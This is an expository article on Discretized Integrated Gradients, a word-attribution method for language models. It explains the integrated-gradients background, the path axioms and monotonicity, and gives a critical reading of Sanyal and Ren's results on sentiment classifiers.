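# Discretized Integrated Gradients: attributing a language model's prediction along paths through word embeddings

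## Integrated gradients and the empty space between words

Discretized Integrated Gradients (DIG) scores how much each word of a text contributed to a language model's prediction. Soumya Sanyal and Xiang Ren of the University of Southern California introduced it in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021). It modifies integrated gradients (IG), an older and widely used method that adds up a model's gradients along a straight line from an uninformative input to the real one. DIG bends this line so that it passes close to real words. Sanyal and Ren tried DIG on BERT (2018) and two related language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa (both 2019), which they used to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

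### How integrated gradients works

Suppose a classifier labels Sanyal and Ren's example sentence, "the movie was good!", as positive. Each input word's attribution is a number that measures how much the word pushed the model towards that prediction. We would expect a large positive number for "good" and a number near zero for "the".

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first looks up each word, or piece of a word, in a table and replaces it with a vector several hundred numbers long, called a word embedding. Everything after the lookup is a calculation on real numbers, so we can calculate how the output would change if the third number in the vector for "good" rose very slightly, even though the word itself can't change slightly. The gradient is the list of these rates of change, one for every number in the input.

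Reading attributions off the gradient at the sentence itself is simpler than IG, but it can miss words that drive the prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced IG, illustrates the problem with the one-variable function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the attribution to $x$ is zero even though $x$ alone produced the output. The same can happen with a confident classifier. If "good" has already pushed the probability close to 1, the gradient is small because a slight further change in the input barely changes the probability.

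IG gets around the flat region by starting somewhere else. It picks a baseline $x'$, an input that carries no information, and collects gradients all the way from there to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output, $i$ picks out one coordinate, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way travelled. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a Riemann sum over $m$ evenly spaced interpolation points:

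$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

So each coordinate's score is its average gradient along the line, times the distance the coordinate moves.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Let $F(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2 + 2x_1$, with input $(2,3)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. The output is 10 at the input and 0 at the baseline. The partial derivatives are $x_2+2$ and $x_1$, and four steps give:

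| Fraction of the way | Point | Gradient in $x_1$ | Gradient in $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | (0.5, 0.75) | 2.75 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | (1, 1.5) | 3.5 | 1 |
| 3/4 | (1.5, 2.25) | 4.25 | 1.5 |
| 1 | (2, 3) | 5 | 2 |
| Average | | 3.875 | 1.25 |

The scores are $2 \times 3.875 = 7.75$ and $3 \times 1.25 = 3.75$, which add up to 11.5. The exact integrals give 7 and 3, which add up to 10, the rise in output from baseline to input. This equality is called completeness, and Delta is the gap between the computed sum and the rise, here 1.5, or 15%. With a hundred steps, the scores become 7.03 and 3.03, and Delta falls to 0.6%. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to get within 5% on real networks, and they recommended checking the sum every time.

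For text, each coordinate of each embedding gets its own score, so "good" gets several hundred scores. Sanyal and Ren add these to get one score for the word. Adding preserves completeness, meaning the word scores still sum to the total change in output, but large positive and negative scores within a word can cancel, and the word's total doesn't show this.

Integrated gradients needs a baseline because credit is always relative to something. To say that "good" caused the positive label is to compare the sentence with one where "good" is absent. For images, a black picture can represent absence, but language has no blank word. Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros. They conceded that it is not a valid input to a text model, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word. Sanyal and Ren give the usual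 choice as the embedding of [PAD], a token with no meaning that is added to make sentences the same length. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, writes the [PAD] embedding as all zeros, which makes the two choices identical, but prefers [MASK], a token that does appear in the training of BERT-type models.

### Why the line is straight

If an attribution looks odd, the model may be leaning on an odd cue or the method may be at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of told these apart. They argued instead from properties that any reasonable method ought to have:

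- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however their insides differ.
- Sensitivity: if input and baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. A companion condition gives a score of zero to any feature on which the function does not depend.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions.
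- Completeness: the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

IG has all of these, but so does a much larger family. Let $\gamma(\alpha)$ be any smooth path that starts at the baseline and ends at the input. The path method for $\gamma$ assigns coordinate $i$ the score

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

and IG is the special case where $\gamma$ is straight. Completeness holds because, at every moment of the journey, the change in output is the sum over coordinates of gradient times movement. Add up the moments and the total change comes out. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, tightened the conditions for this (the function must have bounded steepness and a gradient almost everywhere on the path), and straightness is not among them.

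The path changes how the total is divided between the inputs. In the worked example, the straight line gave 7 to $x_1$ and 3 to $x_2$. Moving $x_1$ all the way first and then $x_2$ gives 4 to $x_1$ and 6 to $x_2$, while moving $x_2$ first gives 10 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. The total is 10 every time. All three paths are monotonic, meaning that no coordinate reverses direction between the baseline and the input.

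To choose among paths, Sundararajan and colleagues added a symmetry requirement. If swapping two variables never changes the function, and the variables equal each other at the input and at the baseline, they should receive equal scores. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with $F = x_1x_2$ on a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The score of $x_1$ is the area under the path and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it, so a path that runs below the diagonal gives $x_2$ the higher score, even though the variables play identical roles. A path that runs first below the diagonal and then above it could balance the two areas, but one can then build a symmetric function that changes only along the part below, which makes the scores unequal again. Only a path that keeps the two coordinates equal throughout gives them equal scores for every symmetric function.

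Sundararajan and colleagues concluded from this that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. That claim was too strong, because Lerma and Lucas constructed another path that satisfies the definition. It runs straight when the two coordinates match at both ends and curves otherwise. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) also proves that its path, which adapts to the model, preserves symmetry. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repaired the result by adding affine scale invariance, a condition under which converting an input from Fahrenheit to Celsius does not change its score. IG is the only monotonic path method that satisfies both conditions. Affine scale invariance forces every path to be a stretched copy of one shape, which rules out any path that depends on where the neighbouring words lie.

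This is arguably a weak defense of the straight line in a text model, because two coordinates of a word embedding will almost never have exactly equal values, so the symmetry condition hardly ever applies. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, also notes that each proof of IG's uniqueness fixes the class of methods in advance. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) restates the point that matters most for DIG, that a bent path keeps the other axioms and puts only symmetry at risk. The axioms therefore allow a different path if there is a good reason to use one.

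### The argument against the straight line

Sanyal and Ren's reasoning starts from the fact that, during training, a language model receives only the embeddings of real vocabulary items. The vocabulary is finite, so the valid embeddings are a finite set of points in a continuous space, as *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) states formally.

The next premise is that points on IG's straight line can lie far from all of those points. This is a matter of geometry, and one can measure it. Halfway between "good" and [PAD] there is usually no word, and IG moves every word of the sentence at once, so the model receives a whole sentence of such in-between vectors. Sanyal and Ren define the word-approximation error (WAE) of a word $w$ as the average distance from its interpolation points $w^1,\dots,w^m$ to the nearest real embedding in the vocabulary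 $V$:

$$\mathrm{WAE}_w = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\min_{v \in V}\,\mathrm{dist}(w^k, v)$$

The WAE of a sentence is the average over its words. On SST2, a standard set of film-review sentences, IG had a WAE of 0.302 with BERT, 0.344 with DistilBERT and 0.669 with RoBERTa.

These figures are clearly above zero, but comparing them between models needs care. Both ends of the line are vocabulary items, so the nearest word to any point on it is at most as far away as the nearer end. The average distance to the nearest word is therefore at most $d/4$ on a line of length $d$, which it reaches when no other words are nearby. This means WAE grows with the distance between words and baseline, and RoBERTa's higher figure may reflect a more spread-out embedding table rather than fewer words near the lines. The measure is sound for comparing two paths through the same model.

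The argument also assumes that gradients at these distant points fail to reflect how the model behaves on text, which geometry alone cannot show. Sundararajan and colleagues had themselves raised a version of this worry about a rival method, speculating that mixtures of input and baseline unlike anything in the training data could produce artefacts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further by including the worry in its definition of faithfulness (how well an explanation reflects what the model used), which requires that training cover the altered inputs on which an attribution relies. IG from [PAD] would fail that requirement, but failing it does not show that the gradients are bad.

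The most direct evidence comes from newer and larger models. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) examined a sentence in which the word "Columbia" leads the model LLaMA-3.2 to predict "liberal". The gradient at the sentence highlighted "Columbia", while IG from a zero baseline attributed the prediction mostly to the earliest words. About one per cent of the way along the line from the baseline, the gradients were large and almost entirely on the first positions, an artefact of the way transformers direct spare attention to the start of a text. IG averages the gradients along the line, so those few large values dominated the result. Further along, function words such as "and" often scored highest.

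That is one sentence, and the same paper's benchmark is less unfavorable to IG. Liu and colleagues deleted the top-ranked tokens and measured how much this hurt the prediction, for six models on two datasets. IG fell well behind the simple product of input and gradient on some models, roughly tied with it on the two Qwen2.5 models, and had the best average of all the methods in one of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer models, found IG the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared. Neither result would be likely if gradients at points away from real words were only noise.

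Some studies have also directly tested what models do with vectors that match no word. Marro and colleagues report that pretrained models such as Llama 3 and Mistral treat a point between two embeddings as having a meaning distinct from both words. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, fed models weighted mixtures of word embeddings and found the next-word predictions nearly identical to those from the heaviest word alone. With a 60/40 mixture, both words left traces in the first two or three layers before the heavier one took over. The two findings are in tension, and both come from text-generating models and mixtures of ordinary words, so they apply only loosely to a BERT classifier and a line that ends at [PAD]. Still, they are evidence against the idea that the space between words is meaningless to a model. They don't resolve the concern about IG, because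 if a halfway point has its own meaning, the gradient there describes the model's response to a word that isn't in the input.

Sanyal and Ren conclude that IG's attributions may mislead. This also needs experiments, because some bad points may barely change an average over many, and a distorted average may still rank the words correctly. Their results give the link modest support. Across their nine combinations of model and dataset, WAE had a mean correlation of 0.32 with log-odds, a score based on how far the prediction drops once the top-ranked words are blanked out. They call this correlation weak and say it is hard to tell whether one causes the other.

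## How DIG builds a path through nearby words

DIG keeps the basic recipe of integrated gradients, which multiplies gradients by distance moved, and changes where the interpolation points lie. Sanyal and Ren define the score of coordinate $i$ as

$$\mathrm{DIG}_i(x) = \int_{x'_i}^{x_i} \frac{\partial F(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\,dx_i^k$$

where $x^k$ is the $k$-th interpolation point. This is the path method of the previous section in different notation. In practice a computer evaluates a sum:

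$$\mathrm{DIG}_i(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\,\big(x_i^{k+1} - x_i^k\big)$$

Each term is the gradient at one point times the step to the next point. The steps can have different sizes, and one coordinate can move a long way while another barely moves. The only restriction is that the path must be monotonic. A coordinate that has to rise from baseline to input must satisfy

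$$x'_i \le x_i^1 \le x_i^2 \le \cdots \le x_i^m \le x_i$$

and the inequalities flip if it has to fall.

IG is the special case of DIG in which all steps are equal. Each step is then $(x_i - x'_i)/m$, so the sum becomes the average gradient times the distance. The only difference is that DIG takes the gradient at the start of each step and the IG formula takes it at the end. For the earlier example $F = x_1x_2 + 2x_1$, four equal steps give a total of 8.5 with DIG and 11.5 with the IG formula, compared with the true value of 10. Both totals approach 10 as the number of steps grows.

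### Choosing the next point

Sanyal and Ren observe that a path made only of vocabulary words would have a word-approximation error of zero. But it would almost certainly not be monotonic, because each word's embedding would have to lie between the input word and the baseline in all of its several hundred coordinates. DIG compromises by picking a real word, called the anchor, and changing its embedding to make the path monotonic.

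Before any of this, a program finds the $K$ nearest neighbours of every word in the vocabulary. The path then starts at the input word $w$ and works back towards the baseline $w'$, in rounds:

1. Anchor search: choose an anchor $a$ from the $K$ neighbours of $w$.
2. Monotonize: keep every coordinate of $a$ that lies between $w$ and $w'$. Replace each of the others with $w_j - \frac{1}{m}(w_j - w'_j)$, a step of $1/m$ of the way from the word to the baseline.
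3. Use the resulting vector $c$ as the next interpolation point, and repeat.

The point $c$ has the anchor's values in some coordinates and values close to the old word's in the rest, so it is usually not the embedding of an actual word.

Sanyal and Ren offer two rules for the anchor search. DIG-MaxCount picks the neighbour with the most coordinates already between $w$ and $w'$. DIG-Greedy monotonizes every neighbour first, then picks the one that this moved the least. Both aim to keep $c$ close to a real word, but they can disagree. Take a two-dimensional embedding with $w = (4,2)$, $w' = (0,0)$, $m = 4$ and two neighbours, $p$ and $q$:

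| | $p = (1, 5)$ | $q = (4.05, 2.05)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates between $w$ and $w'$ | 1 | 0 |
| Vector after monotonizing | (1, 1.5) | (3, 1.5) |
| Distance moved | 3.5 | 1.19 |
| Rule that picks it | MaxCount | Greedy |

MaxCount picks $p$ because its first coordinate is within the allowed range, regardless of how far the second has to move. Greedy picks $q$, which is almost the same as $w$ but lies slightly outside the allowed range in both coordinates. Monotonizing therefore replaces both coordinates with those of the first point on IG's straight line, (3, 1.5), so the anchor $q$ contributes nothing to the result.

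Real embeddings have far more coordinates, so an anchor will rarely fail in all of them. But the example may help explain why MaxCount had a lower average word-approximation error than Greedy in all nine of Sanyal and Ren's combinations of model and dataset. They describe Greedy as minimizing this error for each single point, but making the smallest change at each round doesn't guarantee the closest path overall.

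### What carries over to the next round

The published description is ambiguous about how to repeat the step. Sanyal and Ren write that the anchor $a$ becomes the new $w$. Suppose MaxCount picks $p = (1, 5)$, so that the first interpolation point is (1, 1.5), and the next anchor is (0.5, 3). If $p$ is the new $w$, both coordinates of the next anchor lie between those of $p$ and the baseline, so the algorithm keeps both. The second coordinate of the path then runs 2, 1.5, 3, which breaks the monotonicity that the step was supposed to enforce.

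The paper's pseudocode never updates $w$, so if run as written, it would repeat the same search every round and return $m$ copies of one point.

A third reading works, in which the algorithm uses the anchor's neighbours for the next search and takes the limits for monotonizing from the interpolation point $c$. The search has to use the anchor because the table of neighbours has entries only for real words. In the example, 3 is outside the range from 0 to 1.5, so the algorithm replaces it with $1.5 - 1.5/4 = 1.125$, and the next point is (0.5, 1.125). This reading fits another of Sanyal and Ren's remarks, that later rounds use "the previous anchor and perturbed points". It also fits the documentation of a later implementation, time_interpret's *Attribution Models*, which describes the output as a monotonic path. The rest of this section assumes this reading.

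### Why more points do not reduce the error

With IG, a user who finds that Delta, the completeness gap, is too large can simply add points. This doesn't work for DIG. Sanyal and Ren varied $m$ for DIG-MaxCount on a DistilBERT classifier trained on SST2 and measured Delta for both methods:

| Points $m$ | IG Delta | DIG Delta |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 9.8% |
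| 300 | 0.7% | 11.0% |

Adding points to a straight line makes every step shorter, but in DIG, $m$ affects the size of a step only in the coordinates that monotonizing replaces. In the example above, raising $m$ from 4 to 300 moves the second coordinate of the first point from 1.5 to 1.99, but the first coordinate still jumps from 4 to 1 because that value comes from the anchor. A sum of gradient times step is inaccurate when the gradient changes a lot within a step, and raising $m$ doesn't shorten these jumps.

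The end of the path has a similar problem. A coordinate that no anchor ever fits moves by only $1/m$ of the remaining distance each round. With 30 points, including the word and the baseline, about 39% of the original distance is left for the final jump. With 300 points, it is still 37%.

This explains why the error needn't fall, but not why it rises. Sanyal and Ren suggest that the path gets longer as $m$ increases, which makes it harder to approximate. If the paths are monotonic, this can be only partly right, because each coordinate travels the same distance from word to baseline however many points there are. More points can make the path longer by making it more crooked, but only up to a fixed limit. The cause of the rise remains unclear.

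The remedy is to fix the path first and then insert the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring points, which halves every step without changing the route. On a path that began with 30 points, one round of insertion cut Delta from 4.9% to 3.7%, a second cut it to 2.8% and a third to 1.9%. After the third round the path has 233 points, so DIG still needs more gradient computations than IG for the same accuracy. The midpoints raised the word-approximation error only slightly, from 0.227 to 0.233.

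The extra accuracy did not improve the explanations. The log-odds score, where more negative is better, worsened from -1.259 without midpoints to -1.181 after three rounds. Sanyal and Ren doubt that the smaller Delta caused this, because the score showed no consistent trend when they varied $m$, for IG or for DIG. But the sum with midpoints estimates the bent path's attributions more accurately, so -1.181 is arguably the fairer score for the path. It is still much better than IG's -0.950 at 30 points.

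### Neighbourhood size and cost

Delta also depends on the number of neighbours $K$. It generally fell as $K$ grew, from 21.4% with 10 neighbours to 4.9% with 500, though it was lower with 30 neighbours (12.2%) than with 100 (14.2%). Neither log-odds nor word-approximation error showed a clear trend, and Sanyal and Ren conclude that $K$ matters little for the quality of explanations as long as Delta stays low. They aimed for an average Delta below 5%, the threshold Sundararajan and colleagues recommended for IG. Of the six values of $K$ they report, only 500 met it.

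The search takes time proportional to $nmK$, for $n$ words, $m$ points and $K$ neighbours. An SST2 sentence has about 25 words on average, so 30 points and 500 neighbours mean roughly 375,000 candidate anchors per sentence, each with several hundred coordinates to check. A computer can process the words and candidates in parallel, but it must find each word's anchors in order because each search starts from the previous anchor. DIG does this search in addition to the gradient computations that IG also needs. To find the neighbours, users run a separate command in Sanyal and Ren's released code for a given model and dataset before they compute any attributions.

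### What monotonicity secures

Monotonicity keeps DIG's points from being real words, so it matters whether the method needs it. Sanyal and Ren say it does, because a Riemann sum requires a monotonic path. Enguehard disputes this using the Riemann–Stieltjes integral, a generalization in which one quantity accumulates as another changes. The points must come in order along the path, but their coordinates may go up and down. If a coordinate turns back, the sum counts that step as negative.

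Enguehard is right about completeness. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, find that both monotonic and non-monotonic paths satisfy it, along with linearity, implementation invariance and the rule that a feature the function ignores scores zero. But they identify two other properties that only monotonic paths guarantee.

Sensitivity is one property that depends on a monotonic path. It requires a feature to get a nonzero score if the baseline and input differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. On a monotonic path, the other features stay constant and score zero, so by completeness, the differing feature receives the whole change in output. A path that reverses direction can violate sensitivity. For example, suppose $F = x_1(1 - x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1,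 and only $x_1$ differs. Along the path (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0), the output stays at 0 until the last leg, where $x_2$ returns from 1 to 0. So $x_2$ gets all the credit, even though it has the same value in the baseline and input, and $x_1$ gets none.

The other property is non-decreasing positivity, which means that if raising a feature never lowers the output between baseline and input, no feature that rises gets a negative score. For example, $F = x_1x_2$ never falls as its inputs rise from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so neither input should get a negative score. But a path that overshoots through (2, 0) and (2, 1) gives $x_1$ a score of -1 and $x_2$ a score of 2, which still add up to the correct total of 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn combine this property with completeness, linearity and the zero score for ignored features to characterize averages of monotonic path methods.

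So monotonicity keeps the individual scores meaningful, which is a better reason for requiring it than the one Sanyal and Ren give. Without it, DIG could step from one real word to the next, but this would help less than it seems to, because the sum would still approximate an integral along the segments between those words. Making the approximation accurate would require computing gradients at points on the segments that don't correspond to any word.

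Under either rule, large positive and negative contributions can still cancel. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* proposes a stricter condition, No-Cancellation Completeness, that forbids this. It proves that a path meets the condition exactly when it is a geodesic, roughly a shortest path, under a distance derived from the model. DIG chooses its path from the embedding table alone, without using changes in the model's output, so nothing in the method makes the path approximate such a geodesic.

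### The choice of axes

Monotonicity also depends on the choice of axes, a weakness that neither side of this dispute raises. Suppose we apply a rotation $R$ to the whole embedding space and adjust the model to undo it before doing anything else. The model's predictions and the distances between words stay the same, and so do the nearest neighbours, but the rotation can change whether a word lies between two others in every coordinate.

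IG's word scores don't change. A word's score is the dot product of its displacement from the baseline with the average gradient. The rotation turns both vectors together, and that leaves their dot product alone:

$$(Rw - Rw') \cdot R\,\nabla F = (w - w') \cdot \nabla F$$

DIG's path can change when the embedding axes are rotated. If we rotate the earlier example so that $w = (4,2)$ lies along the first axis, $w$ moves to about (4.47, 0) and the baseline stays at (0, 0), so a monotonic path must keep its second coordinate at zero. MaxCount still picks anchor $p$, which is now at about (3.13, 4.02), but monotonizing sets its second coordinate to zero. In the original axes, the resulting point is (2.8, 1.4), which is on the straight line from the baseline to $w$, whereas DIG without the rotation gave (1, 1.5). Every later point must also lie on that line, so for this word DIG differs from IG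 only in the spacing of the points.

The effect on word scores appears only in texts with at least two words, because completeness fixes a single word's total score whatever the path. Suppose a text repeats the word $w$, and the model multiplies the first coordinate of the first word by the second coordinate of the second word. The output is $4 \times 2 = 8$, against 0 at the baseline. Both words follow the same path. If it bends once, at (1, 1.5), exact integration gives 6 to the first word and 2 to the second. After the rotation, the path is straight and each word gets 4, even though the model's output for every text is unchanged.

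This doesn't contradict the axioms that Sanyal and Ren list for DIG. Implementation invariance applies to models that compute the same function of the embedding vectors, and the rotated model computes a different function of different vectors. IG can also give different attributions for two models that agree on all real text, because the models can differ in the space between words, where IG takes its gradients. A defender of DIG could argue that training gives the original axes a special role, but that would need evidence. Sanyal and Ren justify the bent path by its closeness to words, which a rotation preserves.

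### Software

Besides the original code, two Python libraries implement DIG. Inseq, which attributes the output of text-generating models, offers it under the name "discretized_integrated_gradients" and builds the path from the embeddings of the model's own vocabulary. In Enguehard's library time_interpret, imported as tint, the function scale_inputs builds the path from precomputed neighbours, by default with 30 steps, the Greedy rule and no midpoints. A separate class takes this path, multiplies each gradient by the step to the next point, and can also return Delta. The class defaults to 50 steps, so users have to set the two numbers to match.

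## What the tests on sentiment models showed

Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on nine ready-made classifiers from the HuggingFace library, one for each pairing of BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa with three collections of film reviews. Two of the collections, SST2 and Rotten Tomatoes, contain single sentences, and the third, IMDB, contains full-length reviews. Sanyal and Ren used all 1,821 SST2 test sentences and, to save computation, a random sample of 2,000 reviews from each of the other two collections.

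The tests compared both variants of DIG with IG and three other gradient methods. Gradient×Input multiplies the gradient at the input by the input's embedding. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline and passes the differences back to the input. GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between the input and a baseline. IG and DIG both used [PAD] as the baseline.

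### Three ways to score an explanation

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a real model, so the tests check a consequence of them. If a method ranks words well, taking away its top words should damage the prediction, and keeping only those words should preserve it. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to the label it predicted for the full text, and let $T_i$ be the top 20% of words in text $x_i$. The three scores are averages over $N$ texts:

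$$\text{Log-odds} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{p(x_i \text{ with } T_i \text{ replaced by padding})}{p(x_i)}$$

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p(x_i) - p(x_i \text{ without } T_i)\big]$$

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p(x_i) - p(T_i \text{ alone})\big]$$

Good explanations have low log-odds, high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The log-odds score compares probabilities, not odds. The formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency follow *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019). Sanyal and Ren's appendix prints comprehensiveness with the subtraction reversed, which would make good scores negative, but the figures in their tables fit the version above.

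Suppose a model is 98% sure that "the movie was good!" is positive, and "good" is the top-ranked word. If replacing "good" with a padding token lowers the model's confidence to 49%, log-odds is $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. If deleting "good" instead lowers it from 98% to 58%, comprehensiveness is 0.40. If the model is 95% sure when given only "good", sufficiency is 0.03.

For DistilBERT on SST2, the log-odds was -0.950 for IG and -1.259 for DIG-MaxCount. Since $e^{-0.950} = 0.39$ and $e^{-1.259} = 0.28$, replacing IG's top words with padding multiplied the probability of the predicted class by 0.39 in a typical sentence, and replacing DIG-MaxCount's top words multiplied it by 0.28. A probability of 95% would fall to 37% with IG and 27% with DIG-MaxCount.

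"Typical" here means a geometric average, which a few large drops can dominate. Comprehensiveness for the same model was only 0.248 for IG and 0.307 for DIG-MaxCount, much less than the 0.58 that a fall from 95% to 37% would give. Both scores fit better if most predictions don't move at all and the rest fall from 99% to 2%. If 25 sentences in 100 fall this way, log-odds is -0.98 and comprehensiveness is 0.24. If 32 do, they are -1.25 and 0.31. The real distribution is surely messier, and log-odds is measured by replacing words with padding, while comprehensiveness is measured by deleting them. Under this assumption, though, DIG's advantage is about seven more overturned predictions per hundred sentences.

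### DIG against the other methods

Each cell gives the scores of IG, DIG-Greedy and DIG-MaxCount, in that order.

| Dataset and model | Log-odds (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | -0.950 / -1.222 / -1.259 | 0.248 / 0.310 / 0.307 | 0.275 / 0.237 / 0.241 |
| SST2, RoBERTa | -0.738 / -0.756 / -0.826 | 0.222 / 0.218 / 0.227 | 0.250 / 0.215 / 0.238 |
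| SST2, BERT | -0.670 / -0.879 / -0.777 | 0.237 / 0.292 / 0.272 | 0.396 / 0.374 / 0.377 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | -0.446 / -0.878 / -0.795 | 0.182 / 0.319 / 0.296 | 0.224 / 0.133 / 0.152 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | -0.733 / -0.683 / -0.470 | 0.226 / 0.198 / 0.121 | 0.084 / 0.100 / 0.213 |
| IMDB, BERT | -0.641 / -1.152 / -0.995 | 0.107 / 0.221 / 0.195 | 0.295 / 0.240 / 0.245 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | -0.424 / -0.501 / -0.467 | 0.208 / 0.257 / 0.231 | 0.189 / 0.184 / 0.190 |
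| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | -0.368 / -0.393 / -0.361 | 0.149 / 0.148 / 0.133 | 0.317 / 0.294 / 0.332 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | -0.789 / -1.056 / -0.874 | 0.203 / 0.267 / 0.237 | 0.418 / 0.416 / 0.430 |

DIG has the best log-odds in eight of the nine settings. Sanyal and Ren write that it outperforms all the other methods in eight settings on every metric, but their figures show it leading on all three metrics in only four: the three with DistilBERT, and RoBERTa on SST2. With BERT, DIG never has the best sufficiency. GradientSHAP has better sufficiency than either DIG variant on SST2 (0.333) and Rotten Tomatoes (0.388), as does Gradient×Input on IMDB (0.231). With RoBERTa, IG has slightly better comprehensiveness than DIG on Rotten Tomatoes and the best scores on all three metrics on IMDB.

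DIG does better against IG alone. DIG-Greedy beats IG on all three scores in six settings, and DIG-MaxCount does so in five. Taking the better variant for each score raises the count to seven, but this gives DIG two chances to IG's one, and a user has to pick a variant beforehand. Some of the wins are tiny, such as a sufficiency of 0.416 against 0.418, and the tables have no error margins. The large gains are with DistilBERT and BERT, especially on IMDB, where DIG-Greedy roughly doubles IG's comprehensiveness with BERT.

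The size of DIG's lead also depends on the 20% cutoff. Sanyal and Ren varied the cutoff for DistilBERT on SST2 and found no log-odds gap between IG and DIG when they removed only the top 5% of words, which is about one word in an average sentence. The gap widened as they removed more words, then levelled off. So the two methods seem about equally good at finding the most important word, but DIG is better at finding the next most important ones. Averaging scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, as DeYoung and colleagues do, would probably have made DIG's lead look smaller.

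*ERASER* also scores a random ranking for reference, which Sanyal and Ren do not. On its film reviews, random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.058, so a method can score above zero even if its ranking has nothing to do with the model. Some of the methods compared with DIG may have been no better than chance. Removing DeepLIFT's top words on IMDB made DistilBERT very slightly more confident, with a comprehensiveness of -0.009.

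*Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats completeness as another measure of faithfulness and stresses that the measures are not equivalent. IG does better than DIG on completeness because its Delta at 30 points is smaller.

### Does closeness to real words explain the gain?

DIG achieved its immediate aim of reducing word-approximation error (WAE), with both variants scoring lower than IG in all nine settings. But the results don't show that explanations improved more where WAE fell more, as they should have if lower WAE caused the improvement. On IMDB, DIG-Greedy cut WAE by about a third with both DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Log-odds improved with DistilBERT, nearly doubling in size, but got worse with RoBERTa.

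Similarly, the DIG variant MaxCount has worse log-odds than the other variant, Greedy, in seven of the nine settings, despite its lower WAE. For BERT on SST2, for example, MaxCount has a WAE of 0.173 and log-odds of -0.777, while Greedy has a WAE of 0.249 and log-odds of -0.879.

The weak average correlation of 0.32 between WAE and log-odds adds little evidence, because Sanyal and Ren computed each of the nine correlations from only three points, one each for IG, Greedy and MaxCount. With three points, unrelated, normally distributed values have a correlation above 0.7 or below -0.7 about half the time. The nine published correlations range from -0.68 to 1.00. The value of 0.00 for RoBERTa on SST2 appears to be a misprint, since the scores in the main results give 0.72. Correcting it would raise the average to 0.40, but the individual correlations would still be very noisy.

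A better test is to change how DIG picks its anchor words. Sanyal and Ren tried two random rules on DistilBERT, one that draws the anchor from the whole vocabulary and one that draws it from the word's nearest neighbours. The table shows log-odds, averaged over five runs for the random rules:

| Method | SST2 | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | -0.950 | -0.446 | -0.424 |
| Random word from the vocabulary | -1.217 | -0.834 | -0.474 |
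| Random neighbour | -1.247 | -0.854 | -0.460 |
| Better DIG variant | -1.259 | -0.878 | -0.501 |

The search rules help, as Sanyal and Ren conclude, but most of DIG's gain over IG doesn't depend on finding a word related to the one in the text. Choosing a random word from anywhere in the vocabulary gives 86% of that gain on SST2, 90% on IMDB and 65% on Rotten Tomatoes. Restricting the choice to neighbours adds a little on the first two datasets and makes the result slightly worse on the third.

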